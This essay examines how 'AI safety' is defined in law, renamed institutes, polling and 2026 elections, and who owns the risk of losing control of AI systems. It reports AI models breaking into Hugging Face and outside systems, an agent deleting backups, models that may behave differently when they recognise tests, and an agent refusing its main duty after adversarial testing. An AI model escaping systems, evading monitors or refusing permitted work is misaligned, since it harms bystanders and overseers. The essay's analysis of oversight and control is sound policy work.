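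The ambiguity has had legal effects, but the word "safety" didn't cause them, because the legislature defined its terms. It set a very high threshold for harm and left room for argument over "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased". The hack fell outside the law because the threshold was too high, not because the meaning of "AI safety" was unclear.

Naming a risk can also make a promise easier to check than a general one to "take safety seriously". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleging that OpenAI released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. No court has upheld the complaint. But because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, outsiders can check whether a loss-of-control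 assessment was published.

The hack also changed the politics. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards", as Chen reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly.

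The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, are not yet law. They include a kill switch to halt dangerous releases, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Moses lists two further Californian laws. One creates a voluntary scheme for approved auditors, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited, and Moses finds no rule that sets a standard a model must meet before release.

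### Two institutes change their names

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also said its work "won't change".

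Those statements are not fully consistent, but each was partly right. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and bias was officially outside its focus. But it continued to test advanced models and study loss of control. Its 2026 work on whether models recognise tests, and on whether people can still monitor agents, is alignment research. It still has no regulation to enforce. The experts who led work on the EU's safety chapter still cite the institute as a good example of how to recruit technical staff, and the European unit they want to expand is called "AI Safety".

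The American change was more openly political. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The center would promote American innovation, oppose burdensome foreign rules and assess foreign AI systems. It stayed within NIST, and its main technical task was still to test models, with the companies' agreement, for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.

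It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the same article. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). These changes probably matter more than either new name, because outsiders can't check the center's tests without seeing the results.

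In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a test of hacking ability. A month later the government still hadn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore couldn't tell whether it also covered what models tend to do when nobody is watching.

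### One broad word or a list of risks

A broad word like "safety" helps people with different worries work together. In November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at the Bletchley summit. They would probably have found it harder to agree on a text that ranked extinction against discrimination. Broad terms also stay useful longer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. An institute with a broad remit can take up a new danger without asking the legislature for permission.

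The same flexibility lets a government drop a subject without changing any law. Britain removed bias from its institute's focus through an announcement. Someone who had supported the institute because "safety" seemed to include fairness had no legal text to cite against the change.

Naming each risk gives companies fair notice, which was Hochul's concern, and gives outsiders something to check. Readers can also see what a list omits. NIST's 12 categories, for example, don't include loss of control. But a list can omit risks its writers didn't foresee, and companies have a reason to do only what it requires.

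Lawmakers can use a broad word for an institute's remit and named risks for legal duties. For reporting, Arnold and Llerena propose a wider rule. Companies would report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or show a failure of safety or security, without anyone having to prove deception or loss of control. A regulator could adjust the details as evidence came in. This would mean more work for companies, and a badly designed rule might tempt them to look less hard for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, confidentiality, and longer deadlines for less urgent cases. The extra work seems reasonable, since a short report about the Hugging Face hack would have taken OpenAI very little effort.

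A better list would still not settle how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. California's legislature chose the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but these only determine which risks a developer has to plan for. Under both SB 53 and the EU code, the developer sets the risk thresholds for its own models. A company can therefore identify loss of control as a risk, assess it carefully, publish a summary and release the model at a level of risk that no elected body has approved.

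## What the public takes AI safety to mean

If elected bodies are to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, what voters understand by "AI safety" matters. Nobody seems to have run a good survey on this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, lists large surveys of terminology among the projects still to do, along with tests of whether people understand explanations of the terms.

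Pollsters have often asked people what worries them about AI and whether they favour "safety", but the answers don't show what people think "AI safety" means. Someone can fear that AI will escape human control, for example, without ever having heard of alignment.

### What people find unsafe about AI

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) comes closest to measuring what the public takes AI safety to mean. The polling company asked Americans, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and sorted 4,565 typed answers by the concern each person expressed most strongly. The table matches the results with the specialists who would mostly deal with each problem.

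| Main concern | Share of answers | Closest specialists |
|---|---|---|
| False or mistaken output | 21% | Developers who build with models |
| Malicious use (14%) and deepfakes or impersonation (8%) | 22% | Trust and safety teams |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% | Lawmakers and regulators |
| Dependence on AI and loss of critical thinking | 11% | No safety specialist |
| Job losses and other social or economic effects | 9% | No safety specialist |
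| AI becoming autonomous | 8% | Alignment researchers |
| Privacy and data security | 7% | AI security teams |
| Bias | 7% | Responsible AI teams |
| Environmental damage (2%) and cheating in education (1%) | 3% | No safety specialist |

Almost a quarter of the answers were about dependence, jobs, the environment or education, which cloud developers, moderators and alignment researchers mostly leave out of "AI safety". Respondents in the "lack of control" category mostly meant that nobody was supervising the companies, and one asked who was monitoring the programmers. The fear that people will be unable to control the AI itself is in a separate category, at 8%, where many respondents mentioned the film *Terminator*.

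Civiqs counted only each person's main concern, so the 8% figure doesn't measure how many Americans fear loss of control. It also left out the few people who didn't think AI was unsafe or who seemed confused by the question, though a study of the phrase would need the confused answers. Software helped sort the answers, and staff reviewed the results.

People may also name mistakes first because they have seen chatbots make them. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 American adults in the spring, more of them trusted AI on accuracy than on ethics: 47% trusted it at least a fair amount to give accurate information, and 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

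Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Its question is too different from the one behind the 9% in the table to compare the figures directly, but many people who expect job losses probably wouldn't call them "unsafe".

### When the pollster names the risk

People sound much more worried about loss of control when a pollster brings it up. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC the same month, in which about eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

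It's easier to agree that a risk exists than to think of it unprompted, so the difference between 8% and two-thirds or more a year later doesn't mean that fear of losing control rose by that much. The fear may also have grown, since by September 2026 OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and some industry leaders were warning about the technology. Only asking the same question in both years could separate the two effects.

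"Under human control" is also open to interpretation, so people could give the same answer while wanting different things. An alignment researcher would take it to mean that people can correct a system or shut it down. A nurse might want a doctor to approve whatever the software recommends, and someone else might want Congress to make decisions that companies now make.

### Testing the words

No available poll compares "safety", "security" and "alignment" directly. *Trump and AI* reports the simplest test of one of these words, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in September 2026. Asked which they prioritised most in AI, 76% chose "safety" and 12% chose "innovation". The question didn't mention any drawbacks, and few people will say they are against safety.

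Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults would keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if that meant developing AI more slowly. But the question combined the two, so someone who cared only about keeping their bank details secure could have said yes. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also combined safety with security. It found that likely voters preferred mandatory "safety and security standards" to every alternative they saw.

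A British survey used "safety" in a very broad sense. *UK Compass* reports that 2,774 adults had to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects, including copyright, digital identity cards and access to health service data. They chose safety every time. An illustrator whose drawings a company uses without permission has a real grievance, but hardly any AI safety specialist would call it a safety problem.

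The word "alignment" would need explaining to the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

Researchers could test what the public takes "AI safety" to mean. In an earlier survey, described in GovAI's *Appendix C*, researchers randomly gave people one of four terms, such as "AI" or "robotics", and asked which applications used that technology. The experiment with "safety" and "security" badges suggested earlier for buyers could be run in the same way with the general public, with "alignment" as a third label. Researchers could ask whether a company with the badge must have shown that its chatbot refuses to write hate speech, that hackers can't steal its data, or that staff can stop a model that resists.

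### What candidates talked about in 2026

In the American midterm campaign, AI mostly came up through problems voters already had. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Only the last of these fits a specialist meaning of "AI safety", since trust and safety teams would recognise it as their work.

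Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding tech companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The advocacy group wants Democrats to campaign on this subject, so it has a reason to make the trend look important. Most of the advertisements linked big tech companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption. Some warned about the dangers of AI, and one in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano saying that AI might cause human extinction (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, Transformer newsletter, 2026).

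Polls also show that few people consider AI the most important issue. Fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. After the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI hadn't decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed, but a voter could support one to keep electricity cheap without having any view on whether models obey their developers.

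### What "pro-safety" groups wanted

Two networks of campaign groups fought over AI. According to Transformer, Leading the Future had raised more than $50 million by the first primaries to support candidates it called "pro-AI". Public First, which Transformer calls an AI safety network, opposed it. Anthropic gave $20 million to part of Public First, so being "pro-safety" did not mean being against AI companies. Hashim judged that the safety groups had major victories and the industry groups had little success.

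These labels are a better guide to which side a group was on than to which safeguards it wanted. Before the vote, Hashim and colleagues wrote that "AI safety groups" were publishing new analysis and linked to Tech Oversight, whose main themes were corruption and the cost of living. It urged the winners to reject "light-touch approaches" and Silicon Valley fundraisers. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which is much closer to alignment researchers' concerns.

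Two days after the election, the tech policy coalition Chamber of Progress also asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the coalition hoped for more attention to consumer protection and to access to the technology's benefits. Consumer protection is a reasonable aim, but it could mean requiring clearer labels on chatbots without testing whether anyone can shut a model down.

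### Whether the phrase is partisan

David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, blames the Trump administration and tech interests for making "AI safety" partisan. He writes that they conflated the phrase with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. He says early work on language models made the conflation easier because racial and gender bias were among its main targets. He isn't sure how well the tactic worked.

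Some official actions fit part of this account, such as the White House's request that NIST drop its references to diversity and the commerce secretary's renaming of the American institute. *How AI could drive 2026 midterm elections* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) quotes Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who saw Republicans casting doubt on any regulation of the AI industry and Democrats stressing consumer protection and corporate power. These examples do not prove a deliberate plan to discredit the phrase, since a politician who sincerely dislikes regulation would act in much the same way.

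If the tactic had worked on voters, Republicans should now be much cooler than Democrats towards the word "safety". The polls show fairly small differences:

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civiqs, 2025 | Do not trust AI to be safe | 66% | 62% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Prioritise safety over innovation | 80% | 73% |
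| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% |

The last row, on Trump's AI policy, shows a strongly partisan split of 68 points. The same people differed by only seven points on safety, and some of that gap could be chance, since each group had only a few hundred people. Republicans in this poll also didn't seem to be copying the president, since 73% said they put safety first but only 28% thought Trump did.

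Krueger's claim therefore has some support as a description of officials, but little as a description of voters. Given the polls, he could be right about voters only if "AI safety", as the name of a movement, puts off Republicans who like the word "safety" by itself. That may be so, since "safety" is an ordinary word with pleasant associations. Gallup came closest to testing the full phrase, but its question also mentioned data security.

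### What a broad word wins, and what it may hide

Campaigners who want protection against loss of control over AI have a reason to keep "safety" broad. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A broad meaning allows someone who joined out of concern about children's chatbots to support rules on dangerous models too.

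Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. A case for "safety guardrails" appealed to all of them when it began with present harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face hack, and ended with future catastrophes. The groups were small, and people who like a message may not vote on it. "Guardrail" is also ambiguous, since in a political speech it can mean any legal limit on AI, while a cloud developer would think of a filter.

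That ambiguity is the basis of the opposite view, that a broad word lets a company satisfy the public with content filtering. About half of the answers to Civiqs concerned false output, malicious use, deepfakes or privacy, all of which filters can reduce to some extent. People can also see when a chatbot stops giving bad advice, but they can't see whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, so a company could fix the visible problems and face little pressure over the rest.

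Nobody has shown that the public would accept this as enough. Eight in ten want AI under human control, which suggests that many people would expect more if they knew that filters don't provide that control.

The polls weaken one argument for using "safety" broadly, that voters won't support protection against loss of control unless it comes under a more familiar heading. When pollsters name human control and an off switch, both are at least as popular as "safety". Respondents can endorse these ideas without giving anything up, and an advocacy group commissioned the question about the switch, but the same doubts apply to polls about "safety". Campaigners may still need to talk about jobs and children to get people's attention, but then asking for an off switch by name seems unlikely to lose them much support.

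The difference could matter in the new Congress. Hashim expects a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. But Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the Democrats won with little consensus and will face pressure to pass policies that voters notice in their daily lives. Voters would more easily notice a law that made chatbots filter what they tell children than one that made developers prove they could shut a model down. A member who had promised voters "AI safety" could keep that promise by voting for either law.

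## Who is responsible for the risk of losing control of AI systems

A law requiring developers to prove they can shut a model down would also make clear who is responsible for doing so. Without such a law, people have to rely on general expectations about who should act. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose systems and to "governance actors", such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. This shows whom the experts expect to act, but not whether anyone in those organisations has the job.

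It is more useful to ask whether the risk has an owner. A risk has an owner only if a named person or body has all of these:

- a duty to assess it;
- the means to test for it;
- the authority to stop work because of it;
- someone to report to.

A food factory's hygiene manager, for example, has to check for bacteria, has a laboratory for the tests, can halt the production line, and answers to a director and a food inspector. Without the laboratory, the manager would be guessing, and without the power to halt the line, the manager could only report contamination. A manager who answered to nobody could stop checking without anyone noticing.

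### How seven groups do on the four tests

The table applies the tests to loss of control in typical cases, so a particular bank or cloud company may do better.

| Group | Duty to assess | Means to test | Authority to stop | Someone to report to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Only for some high-risk uses, and mainly for other harms | Can test an agent in their own systems, but can't examine its training | Can switch off their own agents | Their managers and the supplier |
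| Cloud platforms | None as hosts | Could compare a model's behaviour across customers who allow it | Can cut off a customer or stop offering a model | Customers and the model's developer |
| Security teams | For break-ins and excessive access | Access logs and simulated attacks | Can revoke an agent's permissions | The head of security |
| Trust and safety teams | For abuse by users | Classifiers and investigators | Can suspend accounts and restrict features | Managers, and the police for serious crimes |
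| AI developers | Yes, under their own frameworks and, for the largest, by law | The best available, including training records and the model's internals | Can halt training, release or use | Their boards and some public authorities |
| Auditors | Only what the contract covers | Whatever the client lets them see | None | The client |
| Regulators | To supervise developers' assessments | Mostly the developers' own evidence | The EU can require a developer to withdraw a model; California can seek fines | Elected governments |

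Only developers come close to passing all four tests. Security teams can act quickly, and they would probably be the ones to cut the agent's access after an accident like the deleted backups. But they look for access that an agent shouldn't have, and an agent can also do harm with access it needs for its job. Trust and safety teams have no account to suspend when the fault is in the model.

Cloud platforms could do more about this risk than they do now. A platform that runs the same model for thousands of customers might notice a pattern that no single customer could see, although it would need permission to look at their data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop models, so the same company can be responsible for the risk as a developer but not as a host.

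### What developers have committed to

Developers' safety frameworks are the best evidence of who inside these companies manages the risk of losing control of AI systems. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%.

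Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on one part of ownership, explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. They did much worse on measures against loss of control, where the median score was 6% and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Most of them therefore had a procedure for stopping a release but few detailed safeguards against loss of control to check as part of it.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has written down. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published new frameworks since then.

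#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A model crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors or tamper with evidence about their safety.

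In the policy, Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports on such models, covering their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out this kind of sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself, but writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

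Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic retreated from that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a severe loss of control. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer pauses, the chance falls to about 7.8%. But if the other four then take fewer precautions and their risk rises to 2.5% each, the total returns to about 9.6%. In this example, a pause by one company increases the total risk only if its rivals' risk rises above 2.5% each, or if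 the company would otherwise have done research that made everyone safer. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes hasn't arisen yet, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to reverse the change.

Anthropic's named official for this risk is its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions under the version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that Stelling and colleagues read. They couldn't tell whether the officer makes those decisions as part of management or independently challenges them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the rewritten policy as giving vetoes over big advances in capability to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit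 Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its board. Mowshowitz also thinks the policy ultimately depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change it at any time.

The Trust provides part of the reporting line. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This is better than letting management pick them alone, but it doesn't give the reviewers power to stop a release.

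#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control in almost the same words as the EU's code and sorts models into three risk tiers. A model in the lowest tier can deceive people only in narrow situations where someone has prompted it to. One in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. One in the highest can work alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably determine whether it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves.

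The middle tier is hard to test for, since a model that can evade detection in many kinds of test might also hide that ability. OpenAI partly deals with this by leaving a margin of safety. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that it had.

OpenAI won't deploy a model until it has added enough safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the evidence most closely, but it can only make recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. In September 2024 OpenAI also gave a committee of its board the authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

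In August 2026, OpenAI used its authority to stop work after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a hacking test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its older Preparedness Framework. The pause shows that OpenAI can stop work even when this is expensive, but it came only after the break-in.

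#### Google DeepMind

It is harder to tell who is responsible for the risk at Google DeepMind. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework left approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three internal councils as examples. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version, which the company updated in April 2026. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 12% for risk governance, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. They also found that, for models with the most worrying ability to undermine human control, Google DeepMind described ongoing research instead of settled safeguards.

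A council can take responsibility for a risk as effectively as a person can, if everyone knows which council is responsible. If any of three councils might be responsible, an engineer with an urgent concern has to work out whom to call. This problem isn't limited to one company. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the newer frameworks from five leading developers, including the three developers discussed here, still sometimes lacked "clear decision authority".

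### Safety teams that came and went

A company can also keep its framework and dissolve the team that does the work. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times:

- It dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was working on how to control systems much smarter than people, and both of its leaders had just left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken second place to products, and then went to lead alignment research at Anthropic.
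- In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, wrote on leaving that neither was ready.
- It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to the newsletter Platformer, after about a year and a half.

In February 2024, by contrast, Google DeepMind combined existing and new safety teams in a single organisation for AI safety and alignment, TechCrunch reported.

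These changes don't show how much safety work anyone did. OpenAI moved some of the researchers to other teams, where they may have had more influence on products. A company could also keep a safety team and ignore its advice. Records of staff numbers, computing power and decisions that the teams changed would be much better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

The reorganisations matter more for ownership of the risk, because when a company closes a team, somebody else has to take over its duties, and outsiders usually can't see who. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has been more durable. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that OpenAI set it up in December 2023, and the company's 2026 framework still relies on it. The group may have lasted because the release procedure requires its recommendations, whereas a company can close a research team without delaying a launch.

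### The proposal for shared limits

Anthropic's objection to pausing on its own would be much weaker if the leading developers all agreed to stop at the same point. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

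Any such agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that developers can compute for every model, as long as they use the same text and count words in the same way.

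Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That seems likely, because rewarding a model for finishing tasks can make it a better agent without making it better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its models this way.

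Even with a perfect measure of ability, someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If each developer judged its own safeguards, the agreement would add a shared time to stop and check, but it wouldn't make anyone new responsible for the risk. If developers judged one another's, they would have the expertise but also a commercial interest in the answer. An outside body with access to the models and the power to refuse approval would come much closer to passing all four tests.

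### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Cloud Security Alliance, which also sells the Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate, is trying to bring auditors into this work. Its *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) introduced the Catastrophic Risk Annex in April. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Alliance set up for AI security and safety, runs the project with partial funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that has long supported work on AI risk.

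The Annex will extend the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which now has 247 controls, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Annex addresses scenarios in which people lose oversight of a system or it behaves in ways they can't control, with irreversible consequences for society. This is very close to what alignment researchers mean by loss of control. Jim Reavis, who runs the Alliance, describes these risks in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) as a real threat to humanity in the future. The Alliance has otherwise dealt mainly with more ordinary security problems.

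#### What the project is supposed to produce

According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the authors will pick out the existing controls that matter most for catastrophic risk, write new ones where there are gaps, and specify what evidence and tests an independent assessor needs. The tests would cover questions such as these:

- Can an agent get around a step that needs a person's approval?
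- Do limits on its actions stop it from gaining more power than it should have?
- Do the off switch and the means of undoing its actions work under pressure?
- Would anyone notice if it began to behave in an unexpected way?

The April plan has four phases:

| Period | Main work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Turn catastrophic scenarios into controls and decide what counts as evidence |
| October to December 2026 | Write tests that give consistent results |
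| January to June 2027 | Try the assessments at AI labs, cloud providers and other companies, and train assessors |
| July to December 2027 | Publish registry entries, compare organisations and report on the state of these controls |

Reavis writes that the project will use the Delphi method to score risks or controls. Experts give their scores separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. This keeps a senior or talkative expert from dominating the discussion. It is a reasonable way to combine judgments about events that have never happened, but more rounds won't reveal a danger that all the experts overlook.

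#### Progress so far

The project has started, but there is little to inspect. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), which covered the announcement in May, noted that the Alliance had given no specific control text. The project page, Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, names two senior Alliance staff as leaders and describes an expert group already at work, with members from AI safety, cybersecurity and national security.

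In a press release on 5 August, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described three phases of work instead of four and wrote that the expert group "will convene". The difference may only be loose wording. According to the project page, the group will also be drafting controls through 2026 and 2027, whereas the April plan had that phase ending in September. The final deadline is still December 2027, so late drafting would leave less time for the pilot audits. No draft of the controls seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

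The audits will be much more useful if leading developers take part. The Alliance has invited organisations to express interest in a pilot, but has not announced that any developer has agreed to one.

#### What an audit could show

An audit against the Annex could show a lot about whether people are ready to stop a system. An assessor might arrive unannounced at a company on a Sunday night and ask the engineer on duty to halt an agent. The assessor could then check whether the engineer had permission to halt it without asking a manager, how long the shutdown took, whether every copy of the agent stopped, and whether staff could undo its unfinished work.

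The time it takes to stop an agent matters because agents work quickly. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and an engineer needs 20 minutes to stop it, it will take another 200 actions before it stops. That may be acceptable if each action drafts an email, but not if each one changes the settings of a power grid.

An auditor can also apply the four tests of ownership by reading the job description that assigns the duty, inspecting the test records, watching a drill, and asking to see the last report to the board. The auditor could also ask five employees who has the authority to stop a release. If they gave five different answers, the company would have a serious problem, regardless of what is in its framework. Auditors can do all this without understanding a model's goals, so it is a more promising use of them than asking them to certify that a model is aligned.

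#### What it couldn't show

A drill with a cooperative agent tests the switch but doesn't show what would happen if an agent tried to keep running. Assessors could learn more from agents that researchers had trained to resist, though a real fault might not resemble the artificial one. A capable model might also recognise the audit and behave well until it ended. The Annex would therefore provide better evidence about containing a misbehaving model than about whether the model would misbehave.

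An audit can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published safety assessments for two successive versions of its Mythos model in September and November 2026. An annual audit might cover only one of them. The company's procedures would probably change less than the model, so findings about who can stop a release would stay accurate longer than findings about the model's behaviour.

Assessors would also have to watch for side effects. Reavis describes an agent that refused its main duty, posting to a community platform, apparently because repeated adversarial testing had made it too cautious. The agent's own claim that testing was the cause is weak evidence, but the episode shows how an agent could pass a safety test by refusing to do its work. Its owner might then switch off the safeguards to make it useful again.

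The project's independence is another concern. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* lists three security companies and Coefficient Giving as supporting members, and the foundation's advisory committee includes people from leading AI labs. The controls will need the labs' expertise, and Coefficient Giving's money makes the project less dependent on companies with something to sell. But committee members can join the group that writes the controls, so people from a lab could help set the standard used to audit that lab. If the project published its reasons for rejecting proposed controls, outsiders could judge whether the labs' involvement had weakened the standard.

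### Who ought to own the risk

The frameworks and the table mostly support the view that nobody outside a few developers has overall responsibility for this risk today. Public bodies have partial responsibility. The European Commission supervises developers' assessments and can require a company to withdraw a model, but it depends heavily on evidence from the company. Britain's AI Security Institute is very well equipped to test models, but it can't stop a release. Together, the two would come close to having overall responsibility, but they belong to different governments.

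One argument for making developers solely responsible for the risk of losing control of AI systems is that only they can retrain a model and repair it for every customer at once. Sole responsibility also makes it clear whom to blame. If a developer, a cloud platform, a deployer and an auditor share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked the off switch.

That is a strong argument for making developers mainly responsible for the risk, but not solely responsible. A developer that answers only to itself can decide that a risk is acceptable because a competitor is about to release a similar model. Anthropic's policy suggests instead that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts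 from several fields, outside audits before release were among the three most widely supported measures.

The events of July 2026 are another reason for doubt. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching for break-ins by its own models because OpenAI had disclosed one. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and publishing what it found, but an outside body responsible for the risk could have required the search earlier.

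Outsiders may also find it hard to publish what they learn. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined committed the developer to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic didn't interfere when METR reviewed its risk report, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill still has a reason to soften its criticism.

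The remaining view is that everyone who deploys agents shares responsibility for the risk. Cloud Security Alliance's *Downwind AI Escapes* (2026) treats recent escapes by AI models as industrial accidents. The comparison fits the case of Hugging Face, which had to deal with a break-in by models it had neither built nor deployed. If bystanders can be harmed, companies that give agents access to their own systems can hardly leave all responsibility to the developer.

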